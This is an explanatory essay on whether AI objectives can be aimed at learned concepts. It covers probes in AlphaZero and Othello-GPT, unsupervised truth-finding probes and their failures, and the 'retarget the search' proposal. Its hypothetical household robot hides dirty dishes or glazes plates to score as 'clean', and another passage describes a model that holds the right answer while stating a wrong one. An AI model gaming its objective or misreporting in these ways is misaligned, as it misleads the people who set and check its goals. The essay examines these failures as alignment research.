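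$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z^+_t \;\geq\; v^\top z^-_t \quad\text{for all } t\leq T$$

Here $T$ is the length of the sequence. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values keeps the direction sparse. A direction of all zeros would satisfy the condition trivially, so it doesn't count as an answer. The search for advanced ideas used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

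Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. As the student, they took an early copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, and trained it on some of those positions. If the direction captured a real idea, the student should also improve on the positions it had not seen. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts they plotted, the students improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

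The second filter tested novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games, then from those in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always rebuilt it more accurately. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Together, the filters kept less than 2% of the candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Without being told what the concepts were, each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

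| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

"Correct" here means that the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample is tiny and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The first set may also have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. The AI students were compared with a group trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had no comparison group, so their results can't rule out priming.

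In one puzzle for a new concept, AlphaZero combined two ideas that grandmasters already know, provoking a weakness and sacrificing the queen, in a way they would not normally do for a long-term advantage. A grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king, and in AlphaZero's main line this later allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Without the weakness, White would be lost. Schut and colleagues admitted that it is not clear exactly what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept.

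The study complicates the third step. Stronger systems may form human concepts and then come to rely more on other concepts. Schut and colleagues observed that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do, even though McGrath and colleagues had found nearly standard piece values in its evaluation. Both can be true because piece values are averages, which allow many exceptions. A designer who aimed an objective at AlphaZero's concept of a good position would also get those exceptions, and might not recognise them as improvements.

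Experts seem able to learn at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, although Olah's curve predicted that concepts would become increasingly alien beyond human level. But the researchers deliberately selected teachable concepts, and their students were among the best players in the world. The results don't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, and ordinary overseers would presumably learn less of it.

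### The same concepts from shuffled starting positions

Fischer Random Chess, or Chess960, shuffles the pieces on each player's back row before the game. Memorised openings become useless, but ideas like controlling the centre still apply, so the variant can be used to test a concept's boundaries. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses it to study a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. This network is not AlphaZero, and its play drops to nearly amateur level in Chess960.

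The researchers asked experts to label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. They then trained probes on positions from standard chess and tested them on both kinds. With a version of the method that Schut and colleagues had developed, the results were:

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn advances on the queen's side | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Pawn advances on the king's side | 84.6% | 75.8% |
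| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts (secure advanced squares) | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues concluded that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding. They describe the drop in accuracy as 10–20%, but their own results show drops of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points across three kinds of probe. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and most of the accuracy above that level survived, so the evidence fits a partly general concept at least as well as a memorised one.

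The drop might also come from the probes. A probe trained on standard positions may learn cues that only work there, even if the network represents the concept correctly in both games. Probes trained on Chess960 itself did no better, averaging 72.0% against 73.9%, but that may be because they had only a small set of positions to learn from.

To aim an AI's objective at a concept, designers would have to find the concept with some kind of probe and then rely on that probe in situations unlike the ones they used to find it. Here, a change that left most of chess intact made the probe noticeably less accurate, which is a reason for caution about the probe as much as about the network.

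Lomasov and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from about 80–85% in early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They interpret this as a shift towards "alien representations" as the network gets closer to choosing a move. McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar decline for a few concepts in AlphaZero, but suggested that the network uses the information for further calculations and then discards it or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Hex is a partial counterexample, because concepts a player could use to win immediately were clearest in the final layers.

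The early layers are close to the raw description of the board, so a probe might do well there before the network has computed much. Lomasov and colleagues compared layers with one another but did not report a probe on the raw input, a control that the bishop pair example shows is necessary. Without it, a high score at layer 2 followed by a low one at layer 15 could mean that the network represents a human concept early on and later loses it, or that it never formed the concept.

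## Board positions and truth in language models

AlphaZero's input describes every square of the chessboard. A *sequence model*, such as a language model, receives only a string of symbols and learns to predict the next one. Late in 2022, two groups of researchers looked inside sequence models for information the symbols never state outright. One looked for the position on a game board, and the other for whether a statement is true.

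### A network that never sees the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change discs on the far side of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello games. Its vocabulary was 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares start out full). The researchers didn't give it the rules or tell it which squares are next to each other. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, so it could learn which moves are legal but not how to play well.

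On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Some were linear, like the chess probes. Others were nonlinear, with a layer of their own between the activations and the prediction. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong for 47% of squares. These are the error rates at the best layer for each probe:

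| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Training Othello-GPT barely helped the linear probe, but it reduced the nonlinear probe's error rate to below 2% of squares. Othello-GPT must have computed most of the board itself, because the nonlinear probe was still wrong about a quarter of the time on a network with random weights, which also preserves some record of the moves. If the probe had worked out the board from such a record, its success would reveal little about Othello-GPT.

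The version trained on championship games represented the board less accurately and predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time. The comparison doesn't show whether this is because learning to imitate good play leaves less room for an accurate board, or because this version had only about 112,000 games to learn from, less than 1% of what the other had.

### Editing the internal board

McGrath and colleagues had left open whether AlphaZero uses the concepts their probes found. Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board. They picked one square, adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to a different disc there, and then ran the rest of the network. Later layers partly undid the edit, so they repeated it at each of those layers.

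For an edited board with $N$ legal moves, the researchers compared those moves with the network's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the predictions before the edit. Because the two lists are the same length, every illegal move included means a legal move missed. A position with any errors therefore has at least two, so at least 94% of the edited positions had none.

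The researchers also edited boards into positions that no legal game can reach, where the average was even lower, at 0.06 errors against a baseline of 2.59. The network had not been trained on any game leading to such a position, yet it still applied the rules correctly. This is better evidence about boundaries than accuracy on ordinary games, although Li and colleagues chose the edits themselves and did not search for ones that would make the network fail.

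### "Mine" and "theirs"

The failure of the linear probes bothered Neel Nanda, who expected networks to represent features as directions. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes finding a unit that responded on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. This suggested that the network tracked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than the disc's colour.

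In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty". This raised a linear probe's accuracy from about 75% of squares at best to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% that a nonlinear probe achieved with the old labels.

A simplified version shows why the old labels failed. Suppose the network stores +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc:

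| Disc | Player about to move | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | White | +1 |
| White | Black | −1 |

The stored value averages zero for both black and white discs, so it isn't enough to identify a disc's colour. Adding a second number for whose turn it is doesn't help a linear probe, because finding the colour requires multiplying the two numbers and a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum. A nonlinear probe can combine them in the required way, and Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' probe had learned to do this.

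The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one direction to the activations at each layer, with no step-by-step search. This left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the earlier method. They could also erase a disc, which left 0.02 errors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study, also reports a linear representation of the board that affects the network's predictions from about halfway through the network.

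The researchers' concept was very close to the network's but not the same, and the difference would matter to someone designing an objective. Suppose you want an objective to refer to black discs, and you collect your examples from positions where Black is about to move. Nanda found that a linear probe trained this way is nearly perfect on such positions. When White is about to move, you have to reverse the probe's output, because the same direction now picks out white discs. An objective attached to that direction would favour Black on one move and White on the next, and testing only on Black's turns would not reveal the problem.

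Once you know that the network represents a disc as "mine" rather than by its colour, you can work out the colour from whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues remark that "mine" makes perfect sense in hindsight, because Black's legal moves become White's if every disc changes colour, so one set of rules covers both players. But they also warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a unit for the *square* of the distance between two objects, as used in Newton's law. Someone looking for distance might call this an awkward nonlinear code, although it suits the calculation. With human values, a designer might not know which piece of context the network's concept depends on, or that it depends on context at all.

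The network also represents features that researchers had not anticipated. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for discs that had just changed colour, and subtracting it altered the predicted moves roughly as expected. They also found that the network has another way to predict legal moves besides using its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation still worked late in the game, so the network seems to use both methods. A designer who controls one representation of a concept therefore doesn't necessarily control everything the network does with the underlying information.

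### How far the board result carries

Othello is close to an ideal case for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The position and the player to move summarise everything in the past that affects which moves are legal next, however the discs got there. This summary helps a network predict legal moves, and Othello-GPT learned it without being shown a board. Its use of "mine" rather than "black" also hints at convergence. Nanda mentions that another researcher had seen the same thing in networks that play Go, and AlphaZero's designers had built it into the input, which describes the pieces of the player to move.

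Nanda already believed that a model trained only to predict the next symbol can learn a model of the world, and he thought the result strengthened the case. He compared interpretability to studying an alien's brain, which became much clearer once he found the right perspective. He was less sure how often large language models do anything similar. The board takes up about 128 of Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions, two for each square, and the network has room for this because it only has to predict legal moves. A chatbot could often produce a legal chess move by looking up where a piece last moved, without representing the board.

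This is a serious limitation for value pointing. Training pushes a language model to represent human values only as accurately as predicting text requires, and simpler cues may often be enough. Nanda could confirm that his new labels were better because the correct state of every Othello square is known, but there is no such set of correct answers for human values.

### Searching for truth without labels

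Truth is a better example than a board square of the kind of concept a designer might want to aim an AI's objective at. A short program can compute an Othello position, so a designer gains little by aiming at a network's representation of it. But no program can decide whether an arbitrary statement is true, and people often don't know either. Truth can also be confused with similar concepts, such as what most people believe, just as human values can be confused with what people say about them.

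If designers could read from a network what would happen under a plan, they could also judge the plan by their own values without first giving the system a complete concept of those values. The difficulty is extracting this information accurately, which is the problem *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes. Asking a language model directly may not work, because it learns to imitate human text, including the errors.

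Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth in the activations without telling the probe which statements were true. They turned each question into two contradictory statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call these $x^+$ and $x^-$. The researchers subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. The probe then gave each statement a probability $p$ of being true, and training minimised

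$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term is the consistency condition: the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence. For the pair about cats, some possible scores are:

| $p$ of "Yes" | $p$ of "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
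|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first row gives an overall probability of $\tfrac12(0.9+0.8)=0.85$ that cats are mammals. The last row has the same low total but gives the wrong answer. The method, *contrast-consistent search*, can separate statements into two groups without identifying which group is true. To evaluate it, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which takes one bit of information from the labels. They also described a way to avoid this in principle, using statements joined by "and".

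"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested a method that uses no labels on six models and ten sets of questions, covering topics such as the sentiment of reviews and common-sense reasoning. The method averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model that had been trained on most of the questions. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The method therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and using labels. Its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt as that of direct answers, and a probe trained on one kind of question often worked on very different kinds.

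One test began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. In one model, this reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to represent the right answer while giving the wrong one, but it may not have been imitating the false answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may have disrupted its output. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, and the study did not test deliberate deception.

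The consistency condition may also have contributed little. Burns and colleagues tested a simpler method that ignores consistency. It takes the difference between each pair's activations and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Its average accuracy was still 70.1%. Much of the success seems to come from comparing two statements that are identical except for the answer.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

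The method assumes that few features besides truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the condition perfectly. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and set

$$p(x^+)=h(q),\qquad p(x^-)=1-h(q)$$

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The resulting "truth detector" reports whether the number of letters is even. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could express this property or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

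In the first, they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes were meant to classify the reviews as positive or negative. Their accuracy fell to 50%, the chance level, and many of them instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

Real text seldom contains anything like this, but it often contains opinions. In the second experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt said that Alice always answers questions about companies wrongly because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't give her answer to the final question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answers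 about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe in the second experiment may not track Alice's belief at all, since a feature for whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the prompt would give the same results. As with Othello, a label that fits the data perfectly may not be the network's own concept.

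Probes trained with labels still worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the review. Searching by consistency alone failed to pick it out. This is reassuring about the first of the five steps, representing the concept, but discouraging about the fifth, locating it. Labels only partly solve the problem, because they record what people believe.

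Alignment writers welcomed the 2022 result, largely because a method that needs no labels might still work on systems with more knowledge than their overseers. Burns expected a language model to represent only a few truth-like features, such as what a human would say and what the model itself treats as true. Designers could then list the candidates and tell them apart using questions that no human can answer, since the "human" feature should stay near 50% on those questions. One sceptical reader replied that the method's ability to match a model's direct answers was unsurprising, because a network probably has a clear internal representation of whatever it is about to output. The reader still questioned whether truth is represented more simply than the answer that training rewards.

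Farquhar and colleagues doubted that there would be only a few candidates. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. The proposed test also has another weakness. People are often confident about things they don't know, so the "human" feature would indicate high confidence on those questions too.

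### From finding truth to training for it

Later researchers tried to make the search more reliable. EleutherAI found that results varied widely between runs, datasets and models, so finding a good probe might take many attempts. Choosing among the attempts is also difficult, because a probe that detects something irrelevant, such as mentions of bananas, can have as low a loss as one that detects truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a different way of normalising the activations to remove distracting features. The paper notes that after the most prominent difference between the two statements is subtracted, the next most prominent may still not be knowledge.

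In *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), Wen, Ankner, Burns and colleagues trained language models without using a probe or human labels. The results were competitive with training on human labels for tasks involving common misconceptions, mathematics and judgements of helpfulness. They also used this method to train a chat assistant, which outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision.

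Helpfulness is closer to human values than any other concept in this line of research, and the result suggests that a language model's ordinary training already gives it a usable concept of helpfulness. But the kind of training used here changes the model's behaviour without identifying an internal representation that a designer could aim an objective at. And because success was judged by people, the model may only have a concept of what people call helpful.

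## From a located concept to an objective

Even if designers find a direction that represents what users intend, and it passes every test of its boundaries, the system that contains it may still pursue something else. Wentworth (2022) proposed a direct solution in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a post better known by its subtitle, "Just Retarget the Search".

### Changing the goal slot

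Wentworth made two assumptions. One is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, under which the system has an internal concept of some suitable target. This could be human values, what the user intends, or *corrigibility*, which roughly means accepting correction from people. The other is that training produces a general-purpose search process, a part of the system that can take almost any goal and look for ways to achieve it. Designers would then:

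1. find the concept that corresponds to the target;
2. find the search process;
3. rewire the search, or set its input, so that it works towards that concept.

An invented household robot shows the idea. Its world model $M$ predicts the state of the kitchen after each plan $a$, starting from the current state $s$. Its learned concepts score any predicted state from 0 to 1. Its search chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\; c_k\big(M(s,a)\big)$$

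where $k$ is the goal slot, which selects the concept $c_k$ that counts.

| Plan | "Looks clean" | "Is clean" |
|---|---|---|
| Wash the dishes | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Hide the dirty dishes in a cupboard | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If designers change the slot from "looks clean" to "is clean", the robot washes the dishes instead of hiding them. Its predictions, concepts and search stay the same.

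Alignment writers often divide the problem into *outer alignment*, choosing the right target, and *inner alignment*, getting the trained system to pursue it. Wentworth argued that retargeting eliminates inner alignment as a problem, because designers set the objective themselves. He complained that more elaborate proposals tend to move the hard part around without removing it. But he offered retargeting only as a baseline, and did not think it robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

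The robot is easy to retarget because it has separate parts and a single variable for its goal. A trained network may have neither.

### Is there a search to retarget?

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted the second assumption. He considered it a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments in its favour. Search also takes a lot of compute. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then whatever proposes those plans does most of the narrowing down.

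If the robot was rewarded in training for making the kitchen look clean, for example, it may have learned to propose ten ways to hide the mess and no ways to clean it up. Changing the goal slot to "is clean" would then only make it choose whichever of the ten leaves the kitchen cleanest.

Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean trying everything. His follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search*, describes how a person plans a shopping trip. Her calendar is full but there are plenty of shops, so she first finds a free hour and then picks the shop closest to where she will be. She leaves the exact route for later. She spends most of her effort on subproblems and compares few complete plans.

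As evidence that such a process exists, he pointed out that people can take on all sorts of new tasks. Within a couple of years, one colleague had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealt with neighbours' complaints about a party and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas.

Shah then described two designs. In one, the whole system is a search with a single fixed goal, and training would fill it with shortcuts for that goal. In the other, one part formulates subgoals and passes them to a search subroutine. Redirecting the subroutine would achieve little, because the other part would keep sending it new subgoals. Wentworth had the subroutine in mind, but he wanted to change only the "outermost call", the top-level goal from which the search derives subgoals by calling itself. Shah agreed that a trained system could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting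 would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be more specialised and to use search less.

The shopping trip and the colleague's tasks only partly support Wentworth. They show that people can adopt a subgoal when they have some other reason to, such as keeping a job, but not that a person's deepest goals are in a slot. Wentworth thought one could retarget a person's search with good enough tools, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human, because most people act largely out of habit.

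Another alignment writer was sceptical and suggested imagining a person retargeted to prove the Riemann hypothesis, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy and then destroy all intelligent life there. This goal is much simpler than human values, but it is hard to imagine a small brain edit that would install that goal permanently. If values are spread messily across a mind, changing them precisely may be about as hard as building a new mind.

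Designers could avoid the uncertainty by building the search themselves. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, pointed out that retargeting also suits systems that plan with an explicit model of the world. Designers could look for concepts in the model and set the value of each one by hand. They would still have to decide which values to assign, and the concepts might break down when the system learned something new or considered an unusual plan. The system would also have to be safe before it had learned the right concepts. Byrnes thought the system's own intentions might be especially hard to find, because researchers can't simply show it an example of an intention and see which units respond.

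*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) suggests keeping only the world model of a trained system and either training a new decision-maker on top of it or writing a search by hand. Designers would then need to find the target but not the original search. This works best if the system keeps its knowledge in one place, which language models don't seem to do. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it treated the tower as Roman, but prompts about Rome did not lead it to mention the tower. Editing a fact about cheese did not change what the model had learned about particular cheeses. Othello-GPT poses the same problem because it has two ways of predicting legal moves.

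Shah's other reason for preferring more complicated schemes was that they can benefit from imperfect interpretability. In *debate*, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. If one could show that the other was thinking about making pathogens, the judge would learn something useful even without understanding the rest of the network. Retargeting requires finding both the concept and the search, so partial success may be of little use.

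### Shortcuts that serve the old goal

Even a system with a real search may depend on shortcuts that work for only one goal. A*, a standard method for finding routes, always extends the partial route $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n)=d(n)+h(n)$$

where $d(n)$ is the distance travelled so far and $h(n)$ estimates the distance left. A good estimate saves the search from exploring many useless routes. Shah argued that such estimates are specific to a goal, so designers would have to replace the estimate along with the goal, and it is unclear how.

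Wentworth answered that a system can generate estimates by ignoring some of the constraints. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, an estimate that works for any start and finish. He expected a general-purpose search to include methods like this.

Mark Xu, another commenter, gave the harder example of retargeting Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. Its search would still run, but its rules for spotting winning moves and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. Xu thought specialised shortcuts like these could make a system many times faster, and that a retargeted system would therefore lose to rivals that kept theirs. AlphaZero offers some support for this, because its network had learned to compensate for exchanges that its search might leave unfinished.

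Another commenter replied that the AIs that matter most will be good at unfamiliar tasks, so they can't depend too heavily on shortcuts for old ones. After retargeting, they might pursue human values less efficiently than their original goals, but that could be enough if designers retargeted all the leading systems. Xu thought even moderate competition would make this loss of efficiency matter. The commenter's reply is reasonable if there are few leading developers and they cooperate, but retargeting then depends on their cooperation as well as on interpretability.

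### Composing a target that keeps its meaning

Wentworth expected that designers would rarely find the target already represented as a single concept in the system. They would probably have to express it in the system's "internal concept-language" by combining existing concepts, much as CLIP represents jealousy by combining units for success and grumpiness. He guessed that "user intention" or "human mimicry" would be easier to express this way than "human values". *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests aiming the objective at the process people use to work out their values, if the system has a concept of that process but not of the values it produces.

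Composing a target from several concepts brings back some of the difficulty of value specification, because the designer can leave something out. A designer might combine the robot's concepts of "owner", "inspect" and "clean" to mean a kitchen that the owner would find clean on inspection, and forget that the owner also wants the plates intact. This can happen even though these concepts are much richer than distance from the centre of a burning building.

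The concepts may also change after the designer chooses them. In 2024 Arun Jose called this the "pointer resolution problem" and illustrated it with an eighteenth-century altruist who wants to know whether animals have souls before deciding whether to eat meat. The altruist cares about something like whether animals matter morally, but "soul" is the best word available for it. A modern adviser would have to work out what the altruist was asking about, and there may be several candidates.

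Jose argued that a network represents a concept only as precisely as its training requires. If designers retarget the network to a rough concept, it may behave well until it learns finer distinctions, and the original pointer may not determine which finer concept it should follow. For example, when the robot learns about bacteria, "clean" could mean either free of visible dirt or free of germs.

Jose proposed making retargeting part of training, perhaps through the reward, so that the system refines the concept as it becomes more capable. Wentworth had also suggested repeated retargeting, mainly to prevent a misaligned system from emerging before designers had retargeted it. But Jose acknowledged that his proposal requires a well-specified target, since training on a vague one is risky. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from an interpretability company, describes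 a related practical problem: the meanings of a model's components drift during training, and the tools for reading them can become outdated.

### A small error under a strong search

Another plan on the robot's list is to paint the dirty plates with a white glaze. The robot's concept of "is clean" was learned without any examples like this, and it gives the plan a score of 0.99. Suppose that one possible plan in 10,000 gets a wrongly high score in this way, and that the search draws plans at random.

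| Plans compared | Chance that at least one fools the concept |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% |

If a plan that fools the concept scores higher than every plan that truly fits it, a search that considers the fooling plan will choose it. A concept that is right 99.99% of the time can therefore be excellent for recognition but nearly useless as the target of a search over a million plans.

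The force of Shah's objection also depends on how many plans the system compares. If it compares ten, an imperfect concept is fairly safe, but the goal slot has little influence because the proposer has already determined most of the outcome. With a million plans, the goal slot and any errors in the concept both matter much more.

Wentworth's answer was to look for a target that "fails gracefully". Corrigibility might be one, because a system with a slightly wrong concept of it could still let people correct the mistake. But that depends on the mistake, since a concept of corrigibility that is wrong about when people have given an informed order, for instance, could undermine the correction.

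### Understanding values without pursuing them

When the robot's slot is set to "looks clean", it already represents the dirty plates as dirty, but this does not affect its choice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worked, made the same point about people in a 2017 research agenda. Learning that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction does not make people suddenly abhor contraception.

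GPT-4, released in 2023, could answer many moral questions sensibly, and this started an argument about how much such understanding matters. Matthew Barnett made the optimistic case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Because GPT-4 usually gave a reasonable answer when asked about human values, he thought that later versions could serve as an adequate "human value function", which people could use to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. This takes more than understanding, since an AI that understands values might still lie or stay silent when asked about them, but it does not require the AI to care about them. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he agreed that MIRI's writers had never expected an AI to have trouble understanding them.

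Barnett also collected statements in which MIRI's writers had described this part, which he called value identification or value specification, as hard. Soares had written in 2016 that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett concluded that MIRI's writers should now consider alignment somewhat easier than they had thought. Despite those names, GPT-4 doesn't require anyone to write the function down. A designer who used GPT-4's answers as an objective would be pointing at concepts the model had already learned.

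Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to want them. He later added the same point as a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Better bearings might be useful if one could build the machine, but a lack of them is not why it is impossible to build. Barnett objected that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was answering.

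Soares addressed Barnett's question more directly. He argued that the hard part of specifying values is singling out concepts that are still good after something has optimised for them. Answering ethical dilemmas as well as an ordinary person doesn't achieve this, he argued, and ordinary people can't do it directly either. He thought the best approach was probably indirect, telling a system to pursue what careful people would conclude. He warned against substituting a language model's picture of those people, because small errors in how it models human reflection could lead to very different conclusions. But he considered most of the alignment problem to be getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all.

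Barnett asked for an example of moral reasoning that people can do and future models can't. Soares predicted that a model trained only on data up to 1990 would not come up with such indirect schemes on its own if asked what superintelligent machines should do. He admitted that this would test the relevant ability only tangentially, so the exchange produced no prediction that could settle their disagreement.

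Part of the disagreement is about what "human values" means. One commenter pointed out that Barnett meant roughly what people say they value when asked, while MIRI's writers meant something closer to what people would endorse after idealised reflection. GPT-4 provides evidence about what people say they value. Another commenter argued that a program that phones a random person and asks what is good would also be short, but that nobody thinks it would solve alignment. A third replied that the person on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge. That is an advantage, but it makes human values easier to consult without making the system pursue them.

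One further argument explains why better understanding may not help training choose the right goal. Let $K(V\mid M)$ be the number of bits needed to specify goal $V$ using the concepts in world model $M$. If human values $V$ and a rival goal $W$ fit the training data equally well, a learner that prefers short descriptions gives them odds of

$$\frac{P(V)}{P(W)}=2^{\,K(W\mid M)-K(V\mid M)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor world model needs 1,000 bits to describe human values and 990 to describe the rival, while a good one needs 20 and 10. The good model's description of human values is fifty times shorter, but the odds against them are still about a thousand to one because the gap is still 10 bits. A better model improves the odds only if it narrows that gap. The commenter who made this argument suspected that pure prediction might be among the easiest goals to specify in this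 way.

Barnett seems right that a usable judge of outcomes is progress. A modern language model would readily rate an explosion as a bad way to get your mother out of a burning building. But GPT-4's performance does not settle his disagreement with Soares, because Barnett's evidence concerns ordinary questions, while Soares's objection concerns plans that somebody has optimised to get a good rating from the judge. It also has little bearing on the fifth step, since people can consult a judge without any system pursuing the outcomes it rates highly.

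It is also uncertain what it would mean for GPT-4 to pursue anything. One commenter asked Yudkowsky how he knew that the model only predicted human preferences and had none of its own, since how a network was trained does not reveal its internal structure. Another answered that the model outputs only probabilities for the next word, and that anything like an agent may appear only when programmers run it repeatedly inside a larger program. Researchers can investigate this by changing a system's internal representations and watching what it does.

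### Moving the cheese inside a maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that moves a mouse through a maze. Other researchers had trained the network on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right $5\times5$ corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top right corner. The network has 3.5 million parameters, and nobody programmed an explicit goal into it.

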